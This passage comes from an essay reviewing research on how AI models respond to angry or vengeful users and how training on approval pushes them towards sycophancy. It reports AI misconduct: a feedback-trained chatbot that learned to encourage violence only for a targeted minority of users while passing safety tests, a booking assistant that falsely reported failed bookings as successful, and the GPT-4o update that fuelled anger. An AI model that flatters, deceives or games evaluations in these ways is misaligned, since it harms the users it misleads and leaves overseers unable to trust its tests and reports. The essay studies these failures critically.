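Figures about motives have the same limitation. McGaughey and colleagues cite statistics attributing 42% of New York City's homicides in 2012, and 61% of American school shootings, to revenge. These figures are good reasons to take revenge seriously as a cause of violence, but they don't measure the proportion of pupils with a grudge who ever bring a gun to school, which is tiny.

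Fekih-Romdhane and colleagues note that a score on one questionnaire about violent thoughts correctly identified over 70% of people who had already committed criminal violence. That figure doesn't measure how many peaceful people got the same score. The violence also came before the questionnaire, and having been in fights may be one reason people think about them.

### What changes when someone tells a chatbot

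No published study seems to have tracked what people did after voicing violent thoughts to a chatbot. The 2025 research on revenge by McGaughey, Grobbink and their colleagues covers crime victims and killers. Moore and colleagues counted violent messages in chat logs, but not violent acts. For now, any estimate for ordinary users has to be based on studies of other settings, which differ in several ways.

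The hospital researchers asked every patient about violent thoughts, while chatbot users bring them up unasked. Users who do so may be unusually preoccupied with violence, which would make the ratio of 1.5 too low. Or they may talk to the chatbot about everything, which could make it too high. A person who is seriously planning an attack has good reason not to mention wanting to hurt anyone and to ask only practical questions.

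Patients also knew they were answering a question about physically injuring people. A chatbot receives exaggeration, song lyrics, fiction and messages from people testing what it will say. Moore and colleagues found that software often can't tell these apart from real violent thoughts. These errors make violent thoughts detected in chats an even weaker predictor of violent acts.

The base rate varies the most from user to user. For a randomly chosen adult with a grievance against a colleague, it is surely a tiny fraction of the 19% found among psychiatric patients. But a user who mentions having put a former partner in hospital belongs to a much more dangerous group, even if they say nothing about how they feel now. An assistant can learn more from a past act like that than from a lurid fantasy, which is why clinicians ask about past violence.

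An assistant that remembers earlier conversations might notice that a user has returned to the same grievance every week since spring. The hospital study gives some reason to take persistence seriously. However, long-lasting wishes for revenge are not unusual among crime victims, so a woman who still wants revenge on the man who attacked her four years ago isn't showing a rare warning sign. McGaughey and colleagues found one study in which victims felt less vengeful over time and five in which the time since the crime made no significant difference, though most of these questioned people only once, several years after the crime.

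Almost all the prediction research measures physical violence, the outcome a chatbot is least likely to be involved in. The hospital study provides no evidence about false rumours, leaked secrets or emails to the whole company. In the Dutch panel, acts of that sort were at least as common as violence, and they take much less nerve. When a user says "I could kill her" and then asks for help with an email to the whole company, an assistant doesn't have to predict whether the user will act on the wish to send it, because asking for help is already a first step.

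## Whether voicing anger and being agreed with calms people

When a user writes "I could kill her," an assistant might reply, "You have every right to be furious. She's a thief." The user could then calm down and go to bed, or get angrier and send the email. The two main psychological theories about the effects of voicing anger predict opposite outcomes.

### Pressure or rehearsal

According to one theory, anger builds up like pressure until people release it. Josef Breuer and Sigmund Freud argued in the 1890s that holding back emotions can make people ill, and that an injured person gets real relief, or catharsis, only from an adequate reaction such as revenge. Self-help authors later recommended safer outlets, such as hitting a pillow. If this theory is right, an assistant should encourage angry users to say the worst they can think of, because each furious sentence would leave them with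 less anger to act on.

The other theory is that anger works like a script, which people strengthen by rehearsing it. The psychologist Leonard Berkowitz proposed that angry thoughts, memories, bodily reactions and urges to act are linked in memory, so that setting off one tends to set off the rest. A user who describes the colleague's smirk as she accepted the promotion may remember older slights, tense up and start composing an answer. On this theory, an assistant that asks for more details or writes a fourth, nastier draft is helping the user rehearse their anger.

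Many people say they feel better while venting, but that doesn't support one theory over another, because the theories differ on how angry and aggressive people are afterwards.

### What keeps anger going

The psychologist Brad Bushman, in *Does Venting Anger Feed or Extinguish the Flame?* (2002), tested the two theories on 600 students. Each student wrote a short essay on abortion and got it back with terrible marks and the comment "This is one of the worst essays I have read!", supposedly from another student, who didn't exist. A third of the students then hit a punching bag while thinking about the critic, with a photo of the supposed critic on a screen. Another third hit the bag while thinking about getting fit, with a photo of someone exercising. The rest sat quietly for two minutes. All of them rated their anger and played a game in which they could blast the critic with loud noise.

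The students who pictured the critic as they punched ended up the angriest, whereas they should have been the calmest if anger were pressure. They averaged 29.8 on a scale from 15 to 75, compared with 27.3 for those who thought about fitness and 26.3 for those who sat still. They also delivered the most noise. The differences were small. A random student from the group that pictured the critic would be angrier than a random student from the group that sat still roughly 59% of the time. Exertion doesn't explain the result, because the fitness group hit the bag more often.

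Bushman concludes that doing nothing works better than venting, which is broader than the results support. The fitness group wasn't reliably angrier or more aggressive than the group that sat still, so hitting the bag may have had little effect by itself. Thinking about the critic seems to have kept the anger going. Bushman didn't test thinking about the critic without hitting anything, or telling another person what had happened, which is closer to what someone does with an assistant.

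Bushman describes an older experiment that is closer to typing to an assistant. Cheryl Rusting and Susan Nolen-Hoeksema had students read about a professor who treated a student unfairly and imagine themselves as that student. Students who then spent 20 minutes writing about their feelings and themselves were angrier than students who wrote about dull topics such as the layout of the local post office. Typing to an assistant that keeps asking how the user felt could have the same effect, although the students got no replies to what they wrote.

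Bushman also cites a 1977 review which found that expressing anger can lower physical arousal, but only when people direct it at the person who provoked them and don't expect retaliation. Complaining to an assistant doesn't meet the first condition. The company-wide email does, but the colleague could well retaliate.

### What lowers it

Kjærvik and Bushman's *A meta-analytic review of anger management activities that increase or decrease arousal* (2024) combined 154 studies with 10,189 participants. Activities that calm the body, such as meditation, yoga and muscle relaxation, reduced anger and aggression by an average of 0.63 standard deviations, a moderate effect. Activities that raise the heart rate made almost no difference on average (0.02), but their effects varied widely. Jogging tended to make people angrier, while ball games tended to make them less angry.

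The review concludes that its findings don't support venting. But the arousing activities it reports on individually, such as rowing, martial arts and punching objects, don't include talking to someone. The review is therefore good evidence against smashing things in a rage room, but only weak evidence about the effects of venting in conversation.

Calming activities also have less certain benefits for people who are already angry. Most of the studies didn't provoke anyone first. In those that did, calming activities reduced anger by only 0.22 standard deviations, and the margin of error just included zero. The improvement showed up mainly in people's own reports, and when somebody else rated them, it was small enough that it could have been chance. An assistant can still suggest slow breathing, since calming exercises delivered by a digital device helped on average. But breathing can't be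 relied on to settle someone who heard about the promotion an hour ago.

Calming activities that also worked on people's thoughts, such as mindfulness-based therapy, had about twice the effect of purely physical ones (0.73 against 0.34). So a conversation might help if it changes how the user sees what happened, but going over the offence again is unlikely to do that.

### Expecting revenge to feel good

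Angry people often expect revenge to end the matter. Carlsmith, Wilson and Gilbert, in *The Paradoxical Consequences of Revenge* (2008), tested that expectation with an investment game played for small sums of real money. Each of 48 students played with three others, whom a computer secretly simulated. One simulated player urged everyone to cooperate, then kept her money while sharing in everyone else's profits. The researchers let one group of students pay to fine her, and 14 of the 15 whose results they analysed did so. A second group played the same game without hearing about fines. A third group only predicted how they would feel after fining her.

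On a seven-point mood scale, the students who could punish her averaged 3.5, and those who never had the chance averaged 4.8. The forecasters had predicted 4.5. Ten minutes later, the punishers were still thinking about her more than the second group was, which seemed to explain part of their worse mood. Yet every punisher believed they would have felt worse if they hadn't been able to punish her.

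Another experiment, with 75 students, replicated the main result and added a group who watched another player impose the fine. The watchers were in a better mood than the punishers, but no better than students who saw no punishment. If this carries over to an office, the user might feel better having the firm discipline the colleague than ruining her themselves.

These were small groups of students whom a stranger had cheated out of a few dollars. The comparison group also didn't know they could have punished her, unlike a user who has the email ready and decides not to send it. That user may keep wondering whether holding back was sensible or cowardly.

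Other experiments have found that revenge sometimes helps. In-Mind's *When does revenge taste sweet?* describes one in which taking revenge reduced people's aggressive thoughts, though only under certain conditions, and another in which people who took no revenge after a provocation felt angrier. To reconcile the findings, In-Mind's *On the dark and bright sides to vengeance* suggests that revenge may reduce aggressive thoughts and behaviour while making people feel worse. An assistant therefore shouldn't tell the user that revenge never brings relief, but it could reasonably say that people tend to expect more relief than they get.

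That warning also won't persuade everyone. Someone who wants the colleague to get what she deserves may accept feeling worse as a result, and Carlsmith and colleagues note that people often punish for justice rather than to improve their mood.

### The hot-cold empathy gap

People in one emotional state are bad at judging what they will want in another. The economist George Loewenstein called this the hot-cold empathy gap, where "hot" states include anger, hunger, pain and craving. The workers who picked unhealthy snacks for the following week because they were hungry made this mistake. An angry user may also assume at one in the morning that they will always want the colleague ruined, and underestimate how much they will want a quiet working life in March. The Claude users who regretted their messages may have made the same mistake.

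Calm people make the opposite mistake. A user who promises on Sunday never to write to the colleague again may underestimate how hard that will be on Monday, when the boss praises the colleague in front of everyone.

The gap explains only part of the results of the revenge experiments. Carlsmith and colleagues also asked 98 students to read about the game and imagine playing it. Nobody had cheated these students, but they too expected punishment to improve their mood a lot, from 2.4 to 4.3 on the same scale. Since people made the error without being provoked, it seems to come partly from a common belief about revenge. A user who sleeps on it may therefore want something different the next day but still expect revenge to make them feel better.

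### Hearing that you were right

Nobody replied to the angry people in these experiments, whereas an assistant replies and often agrees. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, 2026), Cheng, Lee and colleagues tested 11 AI models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Readers had judged every poster to be in the wrong, but the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases on average. Most of these models are well out of date, so current ones may do better or worse.

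The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 participants to study how such agreement affects people. Two had already appeared in Cheng and colleagues' 2025 preprint, and the journal version added the third.

In the first experiment, 804 people imagined that they were the poster in one of four such disputes. They read a reply from an AI that either took their side or told them they were in the wrong. Those it sided with were 28% less willing to apologise, put things right or change their own behaviour, and rated themselves 62% more in the right. In the added experiment, some participants were told that a human had written the reply. Willingness to repair the relationship fell by 21%, and who participants thought had written the reply made no significant difference.

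In the third, more realistic experiment, 800 people each recalled a real conflict from their own lives and discussed it with an AI over eight rounds of live chat. Those who talked to the agreeing version were 10% less willing to repair the relationship (about half a point lower on a seven-point scale) and 25% more convinced that they had been right.

People still preferred the agreeing AI. They rated its replies 9% to 15% higher in quality across the experiments, and in the first experiment and the live chat they were 13% more likely to say they would use it again. Some called it objective even though it had only repeated their view.

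The comparison may overstate the harm from agreement. In the live chat, the researchers instructed one version of the AI to treat the user's actions as justified and the other to treat them as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable." There was no neutral version, so some of the gap could come from the critical AI making people more willing to apologise rather than the agreeing AI making them less willing. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and add that people often took supposedly neutral replies as agreement.

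The conflicts also differ from the promotion case. In the live chat, people discussed conflicts such as excluding someone or making someone uncomfortable, where they might well have owed an apology. A user whose colleague stole their work doesn't owe her one, so being less willing to apologise wouldn't be a bad result. The experiments didn't measure whether agreement makes people keener to hurt the other person, which would be more useful to know for that user. They didn't measure anger either, so people could have left calmer as well as more convinced that they were right.

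### Three weeks of agreement

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, did use a neutral AI, which offered several perspectives without taking a side. They also followed people for longer. In their main study, they split 1,364 American adults between an agreeing AI, a neutral one, a challenging one that questioned their views, and no AI. Those with an AI had 12 conversations over three weeks about personal dilemmas, such as whether to end a friendship or refuse someone help.

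People who used the agreeing AI felt more understood by it, felt better after the conversations and were more inclined to act on its advice than people who used the neutral one. By the end they were almost as likely to want advice from it as from close friends and family. They were also slightly less satisfied with their social lives (5.5 out of 7, compared with 5.7), although they spent as much time with other people as before.

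In a separate study, 500 people talked briefly with each of the three AIs, unlabeled, and chose one to continue with. More than half (54.6%) chose the agreeing AI, compared with the third expected from an even split. People who chose it tended to say it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, but they were no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice.

One result goes against the idea that agreement turns people against each other. Ibrahim and colleagues had 1,099 people discuss conflicts with either the agreeing or the neutral AI. After one conversation, those who talked to the agreeing AI blamed the other person no more than those who talked to the neutral one, and were no worse at seeing that person's point of view. This doesn't contradict Cheng and colleagues' results, which were about how right people thought they were and whether they would make amends.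 But it gives some reason to suspect that part of the difference Cheng and colleagues found came from their critical AI.

Agreement may also affect whom the user talks to next. In another of Ibrahim and colleagues' experiments, people who had just talked to the agreeing AI were more likely to feel that they had discussed the matter enough. They also expected that making a friend or relative understand would take more effort. Both effects were small, but a user who doesn't call a friend might not be warned against sending the email.

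### Relief from venting to a chatbot

A few experiments have tested whether people feel better after complaining to a chatbot, and their results are more encouraging than the research on punching bags would suggest. In one, described by Singapore Management University, people recalled a frustrating experience with someone. In one session they discussed it for ten minutes with My AI, Snapchat's chatbot, and in another, a week apart, they wrote about it in a Word document. Their anger, fear and frustration fell more with the chatbot than with the document.

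The experiment compared two ways of venting, so it can't show that either worked better than watching television for ten minutes. If writing alone keeps anger going, as the experiment with the unfair professor suggests, the chatbot might have seemed to help partly because it was compared with writing in a document. But the result suggests that getting a response matters, which a theory based only on pressure or rehearsal wouldn't predict.

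In a follow-up experiment in *Emotional Support through AI*, Hu (2026) had 279 people vent to what they believed was either an AI or a human. An AI wrote all the replies. Both groups felt less stressed, less lonely and more supported, by similar amounts. The experiment had no group that didn't vent, so some of the improvement might have come with time.

### Acknowledging a feeling and endorsing a verdict

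An assistant can acknowledge the user's anger, agree with the accusation against the colleague, or approve of what the user did, as in "You were right to shout at her." People could find all three kinds of reply supportive, but the experiments tested different mixtures of them.

The clearest test of acknowledgement comes from a working paper by Hanqiu Li and Margaret Shih, which UCLA Anderson Review summarises. Among more than 1,200 participants, those whose chatbot expressed empathy reported less anger than those whose chatbot didn't acknowledge their emotions. This comparison doesn't show whether taking the user's side would have calmed people more, less or just as much.

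Cheng and colleagues tested replies that judged the user's own behaviour. In their first experiment, they also varied how warm the replies sounded. Some sounded like a close friend, while others made the same points in neutral, machine-like language. The warmer tone had no significant effect on how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends. An assistant can therefore probably be friendly without making users more self-righteous, as long as it doesn't take their side. However, a reply can be friendly without acknowledging the user's anger.

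Ibrahim and colleagues' agreeing AI supported the user's views and reasoning. For the neutral AI, they used a second step to remove any remaining validating or affirming language. That step may well have removed sentences such as "That sounds infuriating" along with the agreement. If so, some of the benefit people got from the agreeing AI, such as feeling understood, might have come from acknowledgement that a neutral assistant could also give.

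The Singapore experiments compared a chatbot with a document, and an apparent human with an AI. They didn't vary whether the replies acknowledged feelings or took sides, so they can't show which kind of reply brought relief.

None of these experiments tested the reply most relevant to assistants, one that acknowledges the person's anger without taking a position on what the colleague did. Ideally, researchers would compare it with a reply that also condemns her and one that does neither, then measure both anger and what people went on to do. Until someone runs that experiment, assistants have more reason to acknowledge anger than to endorse accusations, because there is some evidence that acknowledgement calms people and none that condemning the other person calms them further.

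The rehearsal theory is a reason not to dwell on the anger too long. Acknowledging it once and then asking what the user wants to happen next is probably safer than inviting them to describe the insult a third time. But this is an inference from experiments on thinking and writing, and a good listener might make repetition less harmful.

### Lasting effects and violence

Most of these experiments stopped within minutes. Carlsmith and colleagues checked people's moods after ten minutes, and Cheng and colleagues asked what people intended to do right after the chat, without checking whether anyone later apologised. The Dutch survey found that real revenge is usually slower. A conversation that calms someone tonight could still leave them more certain that they are right next week, when they have time to act.

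The longest study here lasted three weeks, so it doesn't show whether its effects would grow or level off over months. Its AIs also kept no memory of earlier conversations. An assistant with memory could remind the user that they had decided to drop a grievance, or bring it up again just as they were starting to forget it.

None of the experiments measured violence. The closest substitute was in Bushman's experiment, where students blasted a stranger with noise during a game. Researchers could hardly assign people who are thinking about killing someone to a chatbot that agrees with them, and Cheng and colleagues chose fairly minor conflicts to avoid distressing anyone. Grisso's hospital study found more violence among patients whose violent thoughts persisted, so an assistant that prolonged such thoughts might make violence more likely. Nobody has tested whether agreement does prolong them,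 or whether some people lose interest in hurting anyone once they feel listened to.

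## How training on approval favours the impulse, and what could correct it

Cheng and colleagues found that people tend to rate an AI more highly when it agrees with them. An assistant trained on ratings can therefore learn to take an angry user's side. Companies could correct some of this by changing when and how they ask for ratings, but the new methods could also push users towards what a developer thinks they ought to want.

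### From a click to a trained reply

Suppose the user who lost the promotion has to pick between two replies at one in the morning. The inflaming reply calls the colleague a thief, says everyone deserves to know, and supplies the company-wide email. The measured reply says the situation sounds infuriating, drafts a factual note to the manager, and offers to keep an angrier draft until morning. The user picks the inflaming reply. A standard training record holds the request, the reply the user picked, and the one they rejected. It doesn't include how angry the user was or whether they had second thoughts the next day.

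The company trains a preference model on many such records. As *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, developers usually take a language model and alter it to produce a single number, the score, instead of text. They fit the scores using the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952 and ranks items that people have compared in pairs. It assumes that every item has a hidden strength and that people's choices reflect those strengths imperfectly. For two replies, A and B, the formula is:

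probability that a rater prefers A = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If the scores are equal, the probability is 50%, and it approaches 100% as A's lead grows. During training, the developer adjusts the scores until these probabilities match the raters' choices as closely as possible.

The formula treats a rater's mood as noise. That does little harm if moods vary at random, because the errors roughly cancel out. But people who ask for furious emails are nearly all furious when they rate the replies, so their errors skew in the same direction and collecting more ratings won't remove them.

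The developer then trains the assistant to write replies that score well, with a penalty for straying too far from how it wrote before. *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)* (2025) sets out the usual goal, which is to maximise the average score minus a penalty weight times a measure of how far the assistant has moved. If the assistant could only ever give reply A or reply B, the best compromise would be:

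odds of A after training = odds of A before × e^(score gap ÷ penalty weight)

### Seventy per cent tonight, 35% tomorrow

Suppose 70% of angry users prefer the inflammatory reply when they rate it immediately, but only 35% of the same users prefer it a day later. These figures and the penalty weight of 0.5 are invented.

Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the score gap is the natural logarithm of the odds that a rater prefers the inflaming reply. At 70%, the odds are 70 to 30, or 2.33, which gives a gap of +0.85. At 35%, they are 35 to 65, or 0.54, which gives −0.62. The table also shows the gap if the company pools the two sets of ratings, and how each result would change an assistant that previously gave the inflaming reply 20% of the time.

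| | Rated at once | Rated a day later | Both sets pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share preferring the inflaming reply | 70% | 35% | 52.5% |
| Score gap | +0.85 | −0.62 | +0.10 |
| Training multiplies the odds by | 5.4 | 0.29 | 1.2 |
| Inflaming replies after training (20% before) | 58% | 7% | 23% |

The assistant inflames either more than half of these users or about one in 15, depending only on when the company asked for their ratings. If the company pools the ratings from both times, it will conclude that users hardly care which reply they get, even though at least 35% of them changed their minds overnight.

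Training can also exaggerate a majority's taste. An assistant that initially gave each reply half the time would end up giving the inflaming one 84% of the time, although 30% of users didn't want it even while they were angry. With a lighter penalty, small differences matter more. At a weight of 0.1, a 55–45 split multiplies the odds by 7.4. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) also warns that seemingly minor errors in a preference model can grow when a developer trains an assistant on its scores.

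In real training, many ratings come from paid raters, who aren't angry with anyone but also hear only one side and never learn what effect the email had. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) points out that most of the evidence that training strengthens sycophancy is observational, so it is often unclear whether the learned scores, the training algorithm or the combination is responsible. The paper proposes a correction that stops training from increasing agreement with the user's stance and otherwise changes the result as little as possible. The correction wouldn't remove any tendency to agree with users that the assistant had before training.

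The drop from 70% to 35% is plausible for many users. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) describes research in which quick judgements relied on obvious features such as fluency, while later ones could account for consequences and longer-term goals. But in the Dutch survey, nearly half of the people who described their revenge had waited at least a week to take it. Users like them might well give the same rating the next day.

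### Simulated users who rewarded encouragement

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, ran this process from start to finish with language models playing the users. They started with a small chatbot that already had safety training and had the simulated users rate its replies. They then trained the chatbot on the rated conversations and repeated the cycle. Although the models are long out of date, the incentive they were studying still applies.

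In one setting, simulated users told a chatbot therapist about something harmful they badly wanted to do, and rated the chatbot well if it encouraged them. Within a few rounds of training, it was encouraging violence, theft and drug use, and giving advice on how to go about them. The direction of the change isn't surprising, because the researchers had built in the reward. Its speed is more surprising, because the chatbot's safety training discouraged such replies and it could find better-rated ones only through random variation in its own answers.

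Few real people would reward a therapist for encouraging violence, so the researchers also tried a population in which only 2% of users did. The chatbot learned to pick out those users from how they described themselves. It encouraged violence only when talking to them and gave everyone else sensible advice. In the main version, these descriptions hinted that the 2% were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, but the result held without that hint.

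An angry user's message contains many similar cues. Someone who writes "I could kill her" and "you're the only one who gets it" might get a kind of reply the company never sees in testing, because its test questions don't sound like that. In the experiment, standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often missed the harmful behaviour. When only 2% of users rewarded that behaviour, the trained chatbot scored the same as the original.

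The researchers tried two remedies, and both worked less well than they had hoped. When they mixed in ordinary safety data, up to 75% of the total, the therapy chatbot stayed nearly as harmful but scored better on the tests. They also had another AI veto harmful conversations before training. This often helped, but the chatbot could still learn to encourage harm from borderline conversations that the veto let through. A booking assistant, for example, had learned to claim that failed bookings had succeeded. After the veto removed those lies from its training, it learned to talk users out of the trip. Similarly, a veto might remove a reply such as "She deserves it" but let through "I can see why you feel you have no other choice."

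When the researchers let a trained chatbot write out its reasoning before replying, it almost always justified the harmful advice as good for the user. An assistant's stated concern for someone's wellbeing is therefore poor evidence that its advice serves them.

Williams and colleagues chose situations where they expected trouble and never trained on real people, which would have been expensive and ethically doubtful. Their results show that a chatbot can learn to do this from training on approval, but not how often it happens in products. They also note that using paid raters gives some protection, because a model usually knows nothing about the person who will rate it, so it can't tailor its flattery to them.

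### The GPT-4o update

A milder version of the problem reached the public on 24 and 25 April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model that ChatGPT used at the time. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered people and was also "fueling anger, urging impulsive actions" and reinforcing negative emotions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on 27 April and began withdrawing the update the next day.

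The update added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main training signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. The company had also changed how the model used memory and newer data, so the episode doesn't isolate the effect of the ratings. An earlier post, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, gave the simpler explanation that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback.

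The checks before release had the same weakness as the training. A small group of users tried the update and seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no pre-release test for sycophancy and released the update based on the users' response. If angry people like replies that inflame their anger, a company can't detect those replies by asking them whether they like the new version.

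OpenAI said it would give much more weight to long-term satisfaction, and it later promised to let bad behaviour block a release even when user tests look good. It still considers ratings useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. That seems right for many mistakes, since even a very angry user will notice at once if their draft accuses the wrong colleague.

### Quarrels among 1.5 million conversations

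The study of Claude that found users regretting messages they had sent also looked at what people approve of. Sharma and colleagues searched 1.5 million conversations for signs that Claude might distort a user's beliefs, make moral judgements on the user's behalf, or take over actions that ought to express the user's own values. They call this "disempowerment potential" because a transcript rarely shows what someone values or what they did next. AI models rated the conversations as none, mild, moderate or severe. In a check against human labels, more than 95% of the ratings were within one step, which is a lenient standard when there are only four levels.

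Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, distorted beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. When the researchers also counted moderate cases, the rates varied widely by subject. They found some disempowerment potential in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, about 5% of those about health or society, and less than 1% of those about software development, which accounted for around 40% of use. An average across all conversations is therefore a poor guide to how an assistant handles a quarrel.

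One group of severe cases resembles the promotion dispute. Claude acted as a judge in workplace conflicts, lawsuits and family rows, said the user's opponents were "gaslighting" or "monsters", and praised confrontational tactics as "devastating" or a "kill shot". It didn't ask users to consider fairness or proportion, and they used its verdicts to justify increasingly aggressive steps. A language model wrote this summary, and the quoted phrases are illustrative rather than exact. The researchers found that such summaries weren't always faithful to the conversations.

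Users usually asked for these verdicts, with questions such as "am I wrong?", and rarely pushed back on the answers. When Claude risked distorting their beliefs, those beliefs were most commonly about what someone else was thinking or feeling, which an assistant can hardly know from hearing one side of a quarrel.

In about one conversation in 5,500, users showed signs of having acted against their own values. They included people who said "it wasn't me" about messages Claude had drafted. Some reported that the recipient had rejected or blocked them, or that the argument had got worse. Regret is an unreliable sign of harm, though, since most users who had adopted false beliefs and acted on them, for instance by confronting supposed conspirators, went on believing them.

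### Approval before and after regret

Sharma and colleagues examined more than 500,000 conversations that people had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential got a thumbs-up more often than average, whether the risk was to the user's beliefs, judgements or actions. Approval was well below average when the transcript showed that someone had already acted against their values, but it was still above average when they had acted on a false belief.

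This resembles the reversal in the worked example, but the researchers didn't ask the same people twice. They often identified actions against a user's values by the regret the user expressed, so low ratings for those conversations were almost guaranteed. The ratings also covered whole conversations, so they don't show how users would have rated a different reply, and people who leave ratings may not be typical users. The share of rated conversations with disempowerment potential rose over the year, especially around June 2025. The researchers couldn't tell whether this came from new models, users confiding more, or a change in who left ratings.

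Some users may like being told what to do. Sharma and colleagues say their findings could reflect "a robust human desire to defer", and they don't consider deference bad in itself. An exhausted person who asks which of two polite drafts to send may be glad of a straight answer both now and next week. A thumbs-up from that person looks the same as one from someone who will feel tomorrow that somebody else wrote their break-up message.

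### What a preference model rewarded

Developers can train a preference model on other judgements besides users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Sharma and colleagues tested one that Anthropic had trained to reward helpful, honest and harmless replies. They used 360 invented conversations that were likely to lead an assistant to take over, and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 32 replies to each. They picked the highest-scoring reply from larger and larger sets of these, which imitates stronger and stronger training. If the preference model favoured taking over, the highest-scoring reply should have taken over more often as the sets grew.

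The rate hardly changed. The preference model didn't strongly favour taking over, which is better than the users' own ratings would suggest, but it didn't discourage it either. The AI grader sometimes classified near-identical replies differently, so the test may have missed a modest effect.

In one published example, a user has drafted a polite text asking a roommate to pay the bills on time, but hesitates to send it. A reply telling the user to send it scored 1.026. Another reply gave similar reasons but ended by asking what the user was afraid the roommate might say, and it scored 0.626. If these scores follow the Bradley-Terry formula, about 60% of raters would prefer the first reply. The researchers chose examples in which the more directive reply won, so we can't tell from them how often that happens. Telling someone to send a polite text about bills seems fairly harmless, but the same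 directness would matter more if the user were hesitating over the company-wide email.

Developers also use written principles in training. These can discourage what users reward in the moment, but they don't guarantee good behaviour. OpenAI's principles already discouraged sycophancy when the company released the GPT-4o update.

### Rating the reply after the outcome

In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) propose collecting ratings after people know how things turned out. Anyone who rates advice immediately has to predict whether it will help, and the advice can influence that prediction. For example, a user may expect an accusation to work because it is brilliantly written. Waiting for real outcomes would be slow and could expose people to harm, so the researchers have an AI simulate the outcomes. The user gets advice, makes a choice and sees a simulated result before anyone rates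 the advice.

The researchers tested the method on advice about shopping, restaurants and courses, using AI models as the customers. When they trained a chatbot on immediate ratings, satisfaction rose while the customers' choices got worse. In one case, a customer asked for a television with 8K resolution, and this chatbot claimed that two of the sets had it when none did. A chatbot trained on hindsight ratings correctly said that none had it.

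In a study with 200 real people, the two kinds of chatbot received similar average ratings at first: 3.74 out of 5 for the one trained on immediate ratings and 3.69 for the one trained on hindsight. Participants then learned whether what they had bought met their requirements. The first chatbot's rating fell to 2.65, while the second's barely changed, at 3.71. The rate of regret was 64% with the first and 23% with the second.

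These results are impressive, but whether a television has 8K resolution is a matter of fact, and the researchers had told participants what to look for. No such fact settles whether the company-wide email was a success. The method also assumes that people's preferences stay the same, so it corrects mistaken predictions but not passing desires. A furious user who sees a simulation of the colleague in tears may rate the email highly.

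Hindsight ratings could also steer users, because the simulator's developer decides which consequences they see. Liang and colleagues argue that the assistant has no incentive to distort the simulation, since its wording doesn't affect the simulator's errors. But that doesn't protect users from the developer's assumptions. If every simulated angry email gets its author fired, the assistant will learn from the ratings to avoid writing any, including a truthful one that would have exposed a theft.

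A company could instead ask real users the next day, but it would hear only from those who came back, and some of them would already have sent the email. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) describes research in which people valued an option more after choosing it, especially if they had been unsure beforehand. Someone who was unsure but sent the email anyway might rate it highly the next day because they would like to have been right.

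What the company asks also matters. In *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance* (2026), people ranked urgency as the most important reason for wanting help with writing, although it had almost no bearing on what they chose. Their choices depended most on how much effort a task required. When the company follows up, it should therefore ask whether the user is glad they sent the email, and give less weight to why they think they wanted it.

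### Talking before the rating

In *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, Blair, Larson and Law (2025) had people reflect before a system recorded their preferences. In their main study, 21 participants judged whether a character picking apples on a small grid was behaving respectfully. They commented on a few examples, and a language model listed features they seemed to care about and others they might consider. Participants could then revise their definition of respect. They also answered a question about a case the system had difficulty classifying, and the system used the whole conversation to predict how that participant would judge new cases.

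The dialogue system's predictions were 68% accurate, compared with 59% for a version that used examples and explanations but no reflective dialogue. In a second study, of nine people judging moral dilemmas for self-driving cars, the two versions were 65% and 53% accurate. A conventional model reached 79% on the car dilemmas, but it was trained on 30 examples per person, while the dialogue system used six. Reflective dialogue therefore seems most useful when people mean different things by a word such as "respect" and there isn't time to collect dozens of judgements from each person.

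Nobody in these studies was angry, but a similar dialogue could help someone who is. An assistant might ask whether the user minds more about the lost promotion or the missing credit, and whether a public correction would be enough. Some users would realize they mainly want their name back on the project. The company could then record a preference for a reply that gets the credit restored, rather than for the email that was most satisfying to read.

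The dialogue can also change people's answers. Several participants revised their idea of respect after reading the system's suggestions, and Blair and colleagues regard this as a benefit of reflection. But a system that always asked "Might she have been under pressure?" and never "Has she done this to anyone else?" would lead users towards forgiveness and then record it as their own considered view. Participants also judged the test cases after the dialogue, so part of the gain in accuracy could come from the dialogue changing the judgements that the system then had to predict. Developers could check for steering by giving similar users different suggestions and seeing whether they reach different conclusions.

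### Judging events from where the user ends up

Kanwal and Tran want developers to pay attention to how an assistant changes people's preferences over time. Part of their proposal is a measure of reflective endorsement, which looks back on everything that happened from the standpoint of the person at the end. They write the requirement as:

D(τ; θ_T) ≤ ε

Here τ is the whole course of events, θ_T is the person's preferences at the final time T, and D is how dissatisfied the person at time T is with what happened. The developer sets ε, the most dissatisfaction it will tolerate.

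The result depends on the time chosen for T. The company-wide email may fail the test the next afternoon, when the user is dreading a meeting with human resources, and pass six months later if it got the theft investigated. Kanwal and Tran use a fixed end point for simplicity and mention alternatives, such as requiring endorsement over a longer period.

Used alone, the measure would reward an assistant for changing the person who judges it, for example by talking the user, over several weeks, into becoming someone who is proud of the email. The paper therefore adds a limit on influence. Developers would compare how a person's preferences develop with the assistant and under some baseline, such as minimal intervention, and would cap both the total difference and the difference at any one step. A separate condition forbids the assistant from making the factual beliefs behind someone's preferences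 less accurate. This would count against telling the user that the colleague planned the theft for months when nobody knows whether she did.

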